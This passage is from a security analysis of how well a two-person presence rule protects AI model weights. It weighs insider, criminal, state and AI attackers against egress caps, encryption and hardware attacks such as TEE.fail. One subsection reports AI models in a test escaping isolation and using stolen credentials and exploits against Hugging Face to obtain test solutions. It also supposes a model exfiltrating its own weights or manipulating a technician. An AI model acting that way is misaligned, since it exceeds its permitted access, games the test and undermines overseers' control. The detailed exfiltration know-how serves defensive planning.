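| Compromised or malicious website | 8% |
| Email phishing | 6% |
| Insider | 6% |
| Third party | 5% |
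| Other | 13% |

None of the named methods is physical, and neither are the examples Mandiant gives for "other". Even the insiders, who account for 6 percent, were probably mostly off site, because most were North Korean IT workers, who typically take remote jobs under false identities. Mandiant also found gangs bribing employees and contractors for their corporate credentials, which a bribed person can hand over from anywhere.

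Many weights are in commercial clouds, where attackers get in by a different mix of routes. SecurityWeek reports that voice phishing was the starting point for 23 percent of the cloud compromises Mandiant investigated, third parties for 17 percent, stolen credentials for 16 percent, insiders for 14 percent and software exploits for only 6 percent. A laboratory that keeps its weights in the cloud may therefore face more risk from people with valid access than the general figures suggest, though still mostly from people using it remotely.

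eSecurity Planet gives Verizon's third-party share as 48 percent, nearly ten times Mandiant's 5 percent. Mandiant counts only intrusions in which the attacker got in through another organization's accounts or infrastructure, while Verizon presumably counts any breach involving a third party. Neither figure measures how often attackers would reach a model's weights through a supplier.

There are two stronger reasons not to treat any of these percentages as the odds of weight theft. Most criminals choose methods that work against hundreds of companies at once, which visiting buildings does not, but a state that wants one particular file can plan an operation around one building. Terabytes of weights are also harder to hide in network traffic than a customer database, which makes carrying a drive out of the building more attractive than it is in an ordinary breach.

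The samples also lean toward digital attacks, because companies call Mandiant about network intruders but are more likely to call the police about a missing server. Spies are underrepresented in any sample of known cases. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) put the median time before discovery, among intrusions that were discovered at all, at 122 days for cyber espionage and 14 days for all intrusions. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

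The statistics are good evidence that a laboratory with ordinary security would probably lose its weights over a network. They are much weaker evidence of how a laboratory that has already dealt with the common attacks would lose them.

### Recorded cases at AI companies

RAND reported that at least one leading AI model, and perhaps a second, had leaked irretrievably by 2024. It cited Meta's LLaMA, which leaked in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, which leaked in January 2024. Meta had been giving the LLaMA weights to approved researchers when a copy appeared online. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. A presence rule in the developers' own data centers would not have prevented either leak, because the developers had already given copies to outsiders.

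Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, allegedly took trade secrets rather than a model. In March 2024 a grand jury indicted Ding on four counts of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. The department alleged that Ding moved confidential information from Google's network to a personal account while secretly affiliated with AI companies in China. An authorized user can do this from an ordinary desk, so a no-lone zone in the server hall would not have applied.

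News coverage of the Ding case also described an allegation that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China. If that is true, Google's entry records wrongly showed Ding in the building. One person carrying two badges could similarly defeat a two-person entry rule, at least where the door does not also check a PIN or a fingerprint. A rule that two people must stay within sight of each other is harder to evade, provided somebody checks who is there.

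In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with planting a listening device in an executive conference room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. Staff had found the device on September 30, plugged into a USB port on the back of a television. ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026) reported that a hidden camera later filmed the engineer allegedly checking it. The engineer did not enter a plea at the first court appearance. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken any weights, source code or customer data.

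Prosecutors also say the engineer had no authority to enter the room, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026). Ordinary access control should therefore have stopped the visit before any presence rule applied. RAND's ban on working alone covers the system that holds the weights, and a conference room would normally fall outside it. Extending a no-lone zone to meeting rooms would be hard to justify when a camera and searches for hidden devices can catch someone hiding a recorder, as they apparently did here.

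The case complicates the count of physical routes because somebody often has to enter a room to plant a microphone, yet RAND puts eavesdropping under nontrivial access to data or networks, outside its seven physical routes. RAND scores eavesdropping at 2 for OC3, 4 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. A recording of executives would not contain the weights, but it could give a thief passwords or material for extortion.

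### Physical thefts outside AI

Thieves break into data centers, usually for the equipment. RAND describes a 2007 robbery in Chicago in which attackers broke into a data facility, incapacitated the guard and stole servers worth thousands of dollars. It was the fourth break-in there in two years. A two-person rule would not have stopped the robbers, because it governs only authorized staff. A second employee might have been able to call for help, but might also have been attacked.

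The attempted robbery of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank is closer to what a presence rule is meant to prevent. Attackers posing as overnight janitors installed keyloggers on computers at the bank's London offices, as part of a plan to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. Most of the plan depended on using the passwords later, but someone first had to be alone at a keyboard. A bank employee who stayed with the cleaners would have had a good chance of seeing them install the keyloggers.

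## Which attackers a two-person presence rule stops

A two-person presence rule works well against attackers who need time alone at a keyboard, as the fake janitors at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank did. It works less well against attackers who have another way to reach the weights or a colleague willing to help. The verdicts in this section assume that staff follow the rule, that the second person pays attention, and that the machines hold something a visitor could use. A plan is "stopped" if it can't go ahead without another person's help, and "slowed" if it can still go ahead but needs more people or more time.

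### Employees, technicians and impostors

The rule is best suited to stopping a lone employee who has a badge for the server hall and plans to steal a drive. A companion within sight would see the employee remove the drive and could ask why. The employee then has to give up, recruit the companion or find another route.

Spies inside the US military have often carried material out by hand. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) studied 83 people who took material from the Defense Department without permission. All were arrested in or after November 1985 and were convicted or pleaded guilty by the end of 2017. Public sources showed how 45 of them got the material out, and some used more than one method. Seventeen carried it in a container, usually a briefcase or gym bag, and seven hid it on their bodies. Ten used email or fax, four misused courier cards, and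 ten memorized information and physically took nothing.

Insiders can take large amounts of material. Brian Regan, arrested in 2001, carried out more than 20,000 pages in a gym bag. Harold Martin III, a contractor arrested in 2016, allegedly took 50 terabytes over two decades, on paper and digitally, and kept it at home, in a car and in a shed. Fifty terabytes would hold 32 copies of the Kimi K3 download.

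Model weights are too large to memorize, email or fax, so a thief needs a drive or a fast network connection. An employee with a login may choose the network, which a two-person presence rule usually doesn't cover.

Jaros and colleagues concluded that the Defense Department could observe the electronic movement of its material but seemed to have too little protection against people walking out with it. They recommended fewer places to print or copy sensitive material, along with random physical inspections. Unlike a two-person rule, a search at the exit can also catch two colleagues working together. In 1985, a commission proposed making all bags subject to search at military sites. The department did not adopt the idea, presumably because more than 25,000 people pass through the Pentagon alone each day. A server hall has far fewer visitors, so a laboratory could search all of them.

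Twelve of the 83 worked for federal contractors when they began. The rule works even better against a contractor's technician than against a researcher, because many technicians have no login and can reach the weights only by handling the hardware. Their visits are also short and come with a work order, so an escort knows roughly what should happen. The rule stops a lone technician if the escort works for somebody else. Two technicians from the same repair company would also satisfy the rule, but they share a manager and may share a grievance, so they could be more likely to collude.

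An intruder posing as staff may need only a good story to get in, such as RAND's example of someone who claims to have just been inside and forgotten something. Under a presence rule, the intruder also needs an authorized companion, so anyone who sees a stranger alone in the hall has an obvious reason to challenge them without judging whether the story is true. The rule therefore makes a single impostor easier to detect, and it stops one whose companion insists on staying. Two impostors with matching overalls and a work order would appear to comply, so the site still has to check who they are.

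### How often insiders act alone

If insiders usually have an accomplice at work, requiring a second person offers much less protection. Jaros and colleagues break down their cases by motive, method and recipient, but do not count how many people had help from a coworker. They report that 47 of the 83 people volunteered their services to an outsider, while outsiders recruited 24. Undercover agents or informants were in contact with 28 at some point, and the groups overlap.

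These figures describe the relationship between the insider and the buyer. A foreign intelligence officer who collects the documents is a partner in the crime but can't serve as the second person in a secure room, so even an insider recruited by a foreign service may have had no accomplice at work. The large number of volunteers suggests that many plots began with one person's decision, though a volunteer could have recruited a colleague later.

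Insiders have also worked together. John Walker, a Navy communications specialist who spied for the Soviet Union, recruited a friend, a brother and a son. After his capture, the Pentagon founded the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which produced the study of the 83 cases. A ring like Walker's defeats a presence rule only if two members can get into the same room on the same shift. But Walker's case shows that one insider can recruit others, and may start with the people least likely to report it.

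The record is weak evidence for any precise rate of collusion. It covers only people who were convicted, and as far as public accounts show, most of them did not work under a presence rule. Someone who could steal alone had no reason to ask for help. Under a presence rule, some lone thieves might have given up and others might have looked for a partner, so the historical share of lone thieves probably overstates the share a new rule would stop.

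### The arithmetic of collusion

A simple calculation shows why a second person can help so much, and when the benefit shrinks. Suppose 40 people have clearance to enter the hall, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of being compromised, meaning that they work for an attacker, willingly or not. This and the other probabilities in the calculation are illustrative.

The chance that all 40 are honest is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 percent, which leaves a 33 percent chance that at least one is compromised. The chance that exactly one is compromised is 40 × 0.01 × 0.99³⁹, or about 27 percent, so the chance of two or more is about 6 percent.

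Without the rule, an attacker needs only one compromised person to steal the weights. With it, the attacker needs two, so the chance of having enough people falls from 33 percent to 6 percent. There is a 27 percent chance that the attacker has exactly one. If that person successfully recruits a colleague 10 percent of the time, the chance of having enough people under the rule rises to about 9 percent.

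Other assumptions change the benefit considerably:

| Illustrative assumptions | At least one compromised person | At least two |
|---|---|---|
| 40 people, 1% each, independent | 33% | 6% |
| The same, but a lone compromised person recruits a colleague 10% of the time | 33% | 9% |
| 20 people, 1% each, independent | 18% | 2% |
| 40 people, 1% each, plus a 2% chance that their shared employer compromises all of them | 34% | 8% |
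| 40 people, with a 5% chance of a state campaign that raises each person's risk to 10%; otherwise about 0.5% each | 23% | 6% |

Halving the number of cleared people nearly halves the chance of having one compromised person, but it cuts the chance of having two by more than two-thirds. A short access list and a presence rule therefore strengthen each other.

None of these percentages is the chance of a theft. Two compromised people also have to know about each other and get into the hall together, and if they work for different buyers, they may never find out that they could cooperate. The 6 percent is too high in that respect, but it may still be too low overall, because colleagues' chances of being compromised are not independent.

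If the 40 people always work in the same 20 fixed pairs and nobody recruits anyone, the chance that at least one pair is fully compromised is only 0.2 percent. But a compromised person may try to recruit their partner. People who share every shift learn about each other's debts and grievances, and they have months to test how the other would react. If a compromised partner succeeds 10 percent of the time, the chance of at least one fully compromised pair rises to 4 percent. If they succeed 30 percent of the time, it rises to 11 percent, which is higher than the 9 percent in the table.

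Random rotation makes this kind of patient recruitment harder. If all 40 people are on duty and a computer shuffles the pairs every shift, any two of them work together about once in 39 shifts. A conspirator can't choose their next partner unless they also write the schedule.

A shared employer also links the two people. A contractor that cuts pay or announces layoffs gives all its technicians a grievance on the same day. Jaros and colleagues found that work problems, such as a demotion or a revoked clearance, contributed to the decision to take material in 20 of the 83 cases. An employer can also put two people on the same job and tell both to cooperate. In the table, a 2 percent chance of a compromised employer therefore adds about 1.9 percentage points to the risk with the rule and about 1.3 points without it.

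State pressure weakens independence most. In the last row of the table, the average risk per person is still 1 percent, but it is concentrated in the periods when a state targets the site. During those periods, the chance that at least one person is compromised is 99 percent, and the chance that at least two are is 92 percent. On these numbers, the rule would hardly reduce the risk when the laboratory needed it most.

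A state can gain leverage over many employees at once. RAND cites the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which attackers based in China reached tens of millions of records from the government's security clearance questionnaire, which cont
ain the sort of personal information an intelligence recruiter wants. A laboratory that collects similar disclosures from everyone with access to its weights has to protect those files about as carefully as the weights, since a thief could use the files to find the two most vulnerable people.

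### An insider under threat

Threats seem to have been rare in the Defense Department's cases. Of the 79 people with a known motive, five acted under blackmail or a similar threat, real or perceived, and 40 wanted money. Valuable weights could still attract people willing to use force, and RAND points out that even a minor criminal can find out where someone lives.

An attacker can also create the material for blackmail. RAND describes a method in which someone persuades an employee to break a minor rule, perhaps by copying one file, then threatens to expose the employee unless the favors continue. A presence rule may interrupt this early if the favor involves the server hall, because a colleague would see it. It also lets an honest employee under threat say credibly that nobody can do the job alone.

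Attackers can coerce two people instead of one. In December 2004, the Associated Press reported that masked gunmen in Belfast had taken the families of two senior Northern Bank employees hostage and forced the employees to help empty the bank's vaults. The gang took more than $39 million. Both employees were "key holders" who worked in the vault, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *$42 Million Bank Robbery in Northern Ireland*. John O'Connor, a former commander of a detective unit at Scotland Yard, said the robbers had probably chosen two officials because the vault had two sets of combinations and no one person knew both.

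The bank's control was closer to a split secret than to a presence rule, but the same lesson applies to both. Two-person control made the robbery larger and riskier but did not prevent it. O'Connor estimated that the gang had more than a dozen members, with at least four guarding each family. The gang had threatened to kill the families if either official raised an alarm, so the police learned of the robbery only three hours after the robbers had left.

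A two-person presence rule slows an attacker who uses threats, and stops one who can reach only a single employee. A duress code, which looks like a normal login but silently calls for help, would be worth having, although an employee whose children are being held at gunpoint may not dare to use it. RAND's benchmark for SL5 includes proactive protection for executives and for people who handle sensitive material. That protection would have to cover everyone who can serve as the second person, and probably their families.

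### Criminal groups, states and armed force

The rule does not stop a remote criminal group that uses stolen passwords or software flaws, as the previous section's examples showed. It applies only if the group sends someone to the site. RAND notes that capable attackers can anonymously hire local criminals to get into a building, at almost no risk to themselves. A hired burglar or a bribed technician faces the rule like any other intruder or insider.

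A state intelligence service might study the network from abroad for months and need a person inside for only one step, such as connecting a device, which can be very quick. RAND mentions a USB cable, sold for $180, that hides a chip for remote control. A companion watching a technician plug it in would see an ordinary cable.

The service can also get around the two-person rule by placing trained candidates in jobs. RAND observes that many organizations select for similar qualities, so an agent prepared for one employer needs little adjustment for another. The service can also lie about whom it works for. An employee who thinks AI companies are too secretive might agree to help a supposed transparency group, while a colleague might agree to help a group that claims to want slower AI progress. Neither would need to know about the other or about the state behind both.

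Against such a service, the rule slows the human part of the operation but doesn't affect the remote part. The delay may matter if the laboratory's networks are secure enough that the service needs someone in the room. Otherwise, the service can steal the weights remotely.

A two-person presence rule does almost nothing to stop armed attackers, because they can threaten both people. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, as RAND recounts, the military sent soldiers into data centers across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. In such an attack, a second person adds only a small chance that someone reaches an alarm while the attackers are dealing with the other. The relevant defenses are guards, strong doors, and a way to make the weights unusable before the attackers can take them.

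### The organization's own leadership

A chief executive who wants a copy of the weights, or has secretly agreed to give one away, seldom needs to visit a server, because ordering an engineer to make the copy is enough. RAND's list of attack routes includes access that some or all of an organization's leaders approve, often covertly and for payment. It also includes outside pressure, such as an investor promoting a partnership that gives another institution legitimate access.

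If the order does lead to a visit, two employees can carry it out together without breaking the rule. Both depend on the same leadership for their jobs, and they may have no reason to think the order is improper. The rule doesn't stop the leadership unless the second person reports to someone else and has the right to refuse. A customer, a government or an independent board could supply such a person, but none of the proposals calls for one in its presence rule.

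RAND's other measures fit this attacker better. At SL4, RAND recommends vetting investors and other people with influence, and giving the security team enough authority to put security ahead of other stakeholders' wishes. Two witnesses may still be useful afterwards, because one might talk to a regulator or the press, but the copy would already be gone by then.

### AI systems acting through the network

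In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had meant them to. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role on July 21. It had been testing how well they could exploit software flaws, in an isolated environment with some safeguards switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw that let them reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and used stolen credentials and further flaws to get them.

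A later technical report by OpenAI dates the escape from isolation to July 8 and the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to July 11–13. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out some of it. The models gained administrator-level access to a cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code in one small part of Hugging Face's systems to high-level control across several clusters.

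A two-person presence rule at either company would have made no difference because every step took place over a network. Digital monitoring did give people a chance to intervene. On June 27, a tool flagged suspicious activity in an earlier run of the same test, but OpenAI's on-call staff advised that stopping it was not required.

The models were looking for test solutions rather than weights. But a model that tried to copy its own weights to an outside machine could use similar access, and a two-person presence rule would be just as irrelevant. OpenAI's response to the intrusion was also mostly digital. It shut down the research model, moved the affected versions to restricted storage, removed the copies researchers had been using, and began replacing the encryption keys.

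A two-person presence rule would hinder an AI system only if the system needed a person to do something physical for it. For example, it might deceive or pay a technician to connect an isolated machine to a network. A second person would then be as useful against the technician as against any other lone insider.

### What defenders of the rule can answer

Defenders of the rule can accept most of these conclusions and still argue that it is worth having because it deters some people from trying, creates witnesses, and forces a state to recruit two people instead of one.

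Deterrence is plausible but hard to measure, because a theft that nobody attempts leaves no record. The large number of volunteers in the Defense Department's cases gives the idea some support. Money was the most common motive, and Jaros and colleagues thought it usually reflected greed rather than debt. Someone tempted by money but not desperate may well be put off by having to share the plan with a colleague. People who act from conviction, as 25 of the 83 did at least in part, may accept more risk.

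In 32 of the 83 cases, somebody noticed worrying behavior before the arrest, and in 23 of those somebody reported it. Twenty-one spies told someone other than an accomplice or handler what they were doing, and nine of them told colleagues. So coworkers do notice worrying behavior and often report it, but many of these spies were active for years, which gave their coworkers many chances to notice. A weight thief may need only one visit, and a witness who becomes suspicious a week later can help investigators find the thief but can't get the weights back.

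The argument about recruiting two people is the most persuasive, because every approach to an employee risks exposure. Suppose a service keeps approaching employees until it has enough recruits or someone reports it, and that quiet refusals have no effect. If agreement and a report are equally likely, the service has a 50 percent chance of recruiting one person before anyone reports it, and a 25 percent chance of recruiting two. If a report is three times as likely as agreement, the chances fall to 25 percent for one recruit and about 6 percent for two. These inputs are illustrative too, but they show that the rule is more valuable when employees know how to report an approach and trust the company to treat them fairly.

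An intelligence service that hides its identity will be reported less often, and one that can get the weights over the network doesn't need to recruit anyone. The defenders' argument therefore applies well to attackers who have to enter the room, but only weakly to others.

| Attacker | Verdict | Main reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Lone employee with room access | Stopped in the room | A companion can see the theft; the employee's network access is unaffected |
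| Contractor's technician | Stopped | The escort must not work for the same contractor |
| Intruder posing as staff | Made easier to detect | Being alone is itself a violation; two impostors may look compliant |
| Two colluding insiders | Untouched once they are in the room together | Rotation and a short access list make it harder for them to find each other |
| Insider under threat | Slowed | The attacker has to threaten both people |
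| Remote criminal group | Untouched | Nobody enters the room unless the group hires or bribes someone |
| State service using remote and human means | Slowed where it needs a person inside | It may have to recruit two people, or it may use the network instead |
| Armed attackers | Untouched | Force works on two people as well as on one |
| The organization's own leadership | Untouched | Leaders can order a copy or send two obedient employees, unless the second person is independent |
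| AI system acting through the network | Untouched | There is no visitor to accompany |

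## How network limits and encrypted hardware change the value of physical access

Laboratories can make theft over a network much harder by limiting how much data leaves their machines and by encrypting the weights. The strongest case for physical controls is that, once these measures are in place, the fastest way to steal a model may be to carry it out of the building.

### Slowing the network to a trickle

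Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* pointed out in 2024 that egress limits, or caps on outgoing data, suit weights unusually well because weights are very large files. Source code or a dissident's emails are small enough to fit under almost any cap.

RAND suggests caps on outgoing data at three security levels. At SL3, one option lets researchers run any code on the weights through an interface that returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour. At SL4, the cap covers every continuous connection out of the protected machines, and hardware enforces it, for example with a cable that can't carry more. RAND suggests limiting the annual total to about 5 percent of the weights' size. At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave an isolated network, including anything people carry out on drives or paper.

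For one terabyte of weights, the caps give these times:

| Way out | Full copy | Usable copy a tenth of the size | Usable copy a hundredth of the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 interface, 400 kilobytes an hour | 285 years | 28.5 years | 2.9 years |
| SL4 cap, 5 percent a year | 20 years | 2 years | 73 days |
| SL5 cap, 50 gigabytes a month | 20 months | 2 months | 6 days |
| Uncapped ten-gigabit link | 13 minutes | 80 seconds | 8 seconds |
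| Drive written at 5 gigabytes a second | 200 seconds | 20 seconds | 2 seconds |

The smaller copies matter because a thief doesn't need every bit. Many models still work well at four bits per parameter, and part of a model may be dangerous without the rest. RAND therefore advises assuming that a usable copy is at most a tenth of the weights' current size. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that weights can be compressed 16 to 100 times. They demonstrated the 16-fold ratio on a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, and their evidence for higher ratios on larger models is less direct. They also started from sixteen-bit weights, so a file already stored at four bits would shrink about fourfold rather than 16-fold.

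A slow transfer gives defenders more time to notice it. Suppose they have a 1 percent chance of discovering the theft each day. A two-year transfer would then escape notice with a probability of 0.99⁷³⁰, or about 0.07 percent, while a 73-day transfer would escape notice about 48 percent of the time. A data cap that seems adequate today could become inadequate if better compression shortens the transfer.

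RAND's example figures aren't fully consistent. For a one-terabyte model, the SL5 cap allows 600 gigabytes a year, twelve times as much as the SL4 cap. The difference makes some sense because several people must review and approve each extraction from the SL5 network, while the SL4 cap applies to automatic connections. The two SL3 limits are harder to reconcile. RAND suggests keeping total output below 1 percent of the weights' size per year, but also suggests a monthly quota of one gigabyte for each of up to 50 accounts. Fifty researchers who used their full quotas would take out 60 percent of a one-terabyte model in a year. An evaluator should ask for the total across all accounts and connections, and compare it with the size of the smallest usable copy of the model.

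Caps also make it hard to serve a popular product. A cap of 5 percent of a terabyte per year allows about 137 megabytes of output a day. If each user receives ten pages of text a day, or roughly 30 kilobytes, one protected installation could serve only about 4,600 people. A developer could build a thousand such installations, but an attacker who compromised all of them could collect 50 full copies of the weights a year without exceeding any single cap. RAND reported a heated debate among its experts about output limits. Some considered them an incredibly useful tool that would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely harm that work.

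The caps are easier to apply to a model that only the laboratory's own staff use. Thiergart and colleagues place a physical bandwidth limit around each weight enclave, meant to hold even if every other defense against network theft fails. To save bandwidth, they suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before the answers leave the enclave. Their draft does not yet set a number for the limit.

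The egress controls that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 can block outgoing traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. The company wants to eventually set limits so low that a thief would struggle to finish copying the weights before being caught, even after compromising much of its network. Anthropic gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how close its limits were to any row of the table.

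The case for guarding the room depends heavily on those missing figures. Without a network cap, a thief can steal the weights over the network in 13 minutes at no physical risk. With RAND's SL4 cap, copying them to a drive is about three million times faster than sending them over the network.

### Getting around the cap by hand

The cap is a piece of equipment in the building, so someone alone with the machines could replace a slow cable with an ordinary one, or connect a server to a network that the cap doesn't cover. At SL5, RAND asks for frequent inspections, for example weekly, to look for replaced cables and unauthorized devices. But an ordinary ten-gigabit cable could carry out a terabyte within minutes. A second person has a chance to stop the change as it happens.

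A strict cap also means that more data legitimately leaves by hand. Under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, any transfer too large for an enclave's cap must leave on encrypted physical media. They give the speculative example of a training run spread over several sites that exchange updates this way every day. Staff at such a laboratory would regularly carry out drives of valuable data, and one extra drive might not attract much attention.

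Still, being in the room is only part of a theft. The 200 seconds in the table covers writing the data and assumes that the thief can get readable weights from a machine. RAND's SL4 measures include removing USB ports or filling them with epoxy, and setting machines to refuse external connections. A technician who can't log in may have to take a drive that is already there, and its value depends on whether the data on it is encrypted.

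### A stolen drive and a 32-byte key

With encryption at rest, a storage system scrambles the weights before writing them to a drive. RAND specifies 256-bit encryption and a key management system, which stores the keys securely and releases them only after authentication. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so a thief who takes only the drive can't find the key by trying every value.

This protection depends on where the key is. If a server keeps its own key so that it can restart unattended, a thief who takes the whole server may get the key too. If the key is on a separate system, the server has to request it over the internal network, which it can't do once it has left the building.

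The thief then needs to obtain a 256-bit (32-byte) key instead of moving terabytes. The egress limit doesn't protect a key this small, because even RAND's SL3 interface would let it through in about a third of a second. A person could also write the key on a slip of paper as 64 characters.

An attacker could therefore have a hacker abroad steal the key over the network and bribe a technician to take the encrypted drive. The attacker needs both to read the weights. The egress limit forces the attacker to send someone for the drive, and a presence rule makes the drive difficult to take. The rule can thus help against a partly remote theft, but only if digital defenses already prevent the attacker from copying the weights out over the network, which would be easier.

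A hardware security module makes encryption keys harder to steal because it uses them internally without revealing them. A laboratory can also require a quorum to approve their use. At SL5, RAND would also eliminate every recovery procedure for lost keys. This would prevent an impostor from exploiting one, but the laboratory could permanently lose data if it lost its keys.

### How confidential computing protects weights in use

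Confidential computing extends encryption to weights in use, to keep them hidden from everyone who administers the machine. The process, which Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, describes in general terms, would work roughly like this for a model:

1. The processor sets aside a protected region of memory, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts whatever it stores there. The operating system and the cloud company's administrators can't read it.
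2. The laboratory's program starts inside the region, and the processor records a digital fingerprint of the code.
3. The processor produces a signed report containing the fingerprint. The signing key comes from a secret inside the chip, and the chipmaker vouches for it. This step is called remote attestation.
4. The laboratory's key server checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches approved code.
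5. If both checks succeed, the key server sends the decryption key into the protected region. The program decrypts the weights there, runs the model and returns only its answers.

Attestation shows which code is running, but someone still has to make sure that the code is safe. RAND therefore wants audited code that cannot output the weights or the key. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation and code verification on Nvidia's Blackwell AI accelerators rely on a trusted execution environment in the server's main processor, so a flaw there can also undermine the accelerator's security.

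Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) notes that commercial confidential computing has always excluded physical attacks from its guarantees. It was mainly meant to protect customers from a cloud company's software and administrators, and chipmakers relied on the data center to keep attackers away from the hardware.

Performance is another reason. Intel's earlier system for personal computers used stronger memory encryption but protected only 512 megabytes of memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, explain that Intel weakened the encryption when it raised the limit to one terabyte for servers. The newer scheme always encrypts the same data at the same memory address in the same way, which leaks patterns to anyone who can observe the memory traffic. A frontier model would not fit in 512 megabytes, so returning to the old design is not a solution.

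### The memory attacks of 2025

In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that exploited this exclusion. Each required access to the hardware and a device on the connection between the processor and its memory. The equipment was cheap:

| Attack | Protections it defeated | Reported equipment cost |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with older DDR4 memory | Less than €50 |
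| WireTap | Intel SGX, on servers with DDR4 memory | Up to $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with newer DDR5 memory | Less than $1,000 |

SGX protects part of a program, while TDX and SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine. Researchers at KU Leuven developed Battering RAM with British colleagues. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap and, with another researcher, TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues contrast their TEE.fail budget with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for this kind of equipment. A hobbyist could therefore afford the attack, and its cost will not deter a criminal group.

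TEE.fail is the most relevant of the three to AI because it works on recent servers and undermines attestation. The researchers extracted a signing key from an Intel system that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could forge attestation reports for unprotected machines. They also ran work on graphics processors outside the protected environment while passing Nvidia's attestation check. Their targets included blockchain services and software for hosting a language model, but no laboratory's weights. A key server that trusted a forged report could send the key for the weights to an attacker.

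If a laboratory's key server accepts any genuine chip, a thief can buy a server, attack it at home and send its false report from there. Two honest people in the laboratory's hall would not see the attack. A presence rule helps against this method only if the key server rejects every machine outside the guarded rooms.

The TEE.fail attack, by contrast, takes place inside the hall. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) gives its duration as three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts it at about 15. Either would fit into an ordinary maintenance visit. A companion would at least see the technician open the server, though the device might pass for a spare part. Schneier also notes that the attacker must have compromised the core of the operating system, so a technician without digital access would need help from someone who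 has it.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says these results do not change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. Intel also told the researchers that it could not repair the memory encryption with a microcode update, which changes a processor's internal instructions. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that AMD took the same position on scope and planned no firmware updates. Neither company had promised protection against someone who can open the server, so a laboratory that bought confidential computing to avoid trusting a data-center operator still has to trust the operator's physical security.

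### Proving where a machine is

By September 2026, Sakurai considered it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. Work has instead shifted toward proving who controls a machine and where it is. Sakurai proposes that an organization sign a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it manages, so that a key server can reject a genuine chip that does not belong to the organization. The extra check took about five milliseconds in tests.

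Other schemes have the same aim. Intel now offers ownership certificates for its platforms. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organizations, keeps a shared registry of processors and their locations. Its members may see a machine in person before they vote on whether to add it.

These checks would defeat the thief with a server at home, but none of them can detect someone opening a certified server in the right building. Sakurai explicitly excludes that attacker and leaves physical security to the organization that issues the certificate. A key server relies on the certificate as evidence that a machine belongs in a guarded place, so the certificate's value depends on how well the organization guards that place.

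The best reason to take a presence rule seriously is that it protects the hardware from tampering, and the digital defense depends on that. Thiergart and colleagues write that physical security "forms the foundation" for all their other SL5 protections. Someone who secretly changes a cable or reads a server's memory can reopen routes the laboratory thought it had closed, so the small share of physical routes on RAND's list understates what an unsupervised visit could do.

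Locked cabinets and alarms protect the same assumption, and may be enough against strangers and most staff. A second person matters most when someone has permission to open the cabinet, because neither the lock nor the alarm will stop them.

### Hardware that would need less supervision

Better hardware could eventually remove much of this dependency. The sealed devices that RAND wants for SL5 would work like hardware security modules, using a model's weights without releasing them. Each device could run the model or fine-tune it within strict limits, and a tamperproof enclosure would protect it from physical attack. If the design worked, a technician left alone with a device overnight could not take anything useful from it.

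Banks and certificate authorities already keep their most important keys in sealed modules. RAND cites root certificate authorities, which underpin secure web connections, as a precedent for protecting sensitive data while using it at scale. The precedent is encouraging but incomplete, because a key takes up a few bytes or kilobytes, while a frontier model needs terabytes of fast memory spread over many accelerators that need cooling and constant communication with each other.

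In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that, besides having tamper protection, encrypt the data they exchange and store keys where the host server can't reach them. A device that detects tampering might erase its secrets. These features take years to design, and the draft leaves open whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. RAND's specification for its sealed devices also needs revision, since it calls for "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, an American standard for cryptographic modules that has only four levels.

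If such devices become available, supervising every drive replacement in every server hall would be much harder to justify as a protection against theft. Supervision would still be needed in some rooms. RAND expects that training may not be possible inside the sealed devices. If so, the weights would first exist on an isolated network, where staff would have to load them into the devices. An insider could also destroy a copy of the model by damaging a device that erases itself.

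## How to join physical presence to logical authorization

Until sealed devices of that kind exist, a laboratory needs both people who watch the machines and people who approve commands, because technicians in the hall don't see a remote copy command and approvers at their desks don't see someone carry a drive out of the building.

A two-person presence rule and an approval system for commands are not enough if nothing connects them. Two technicians with valid badges could enter a hall together, open a working server and fit a device inside it. They would comply with the presence rule, and the approval system would not stop them because they had issued no command. To prevent this, the door should open only for an approved job, and a machine should lose access to the weights before anyone opens it.

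### Approving commands

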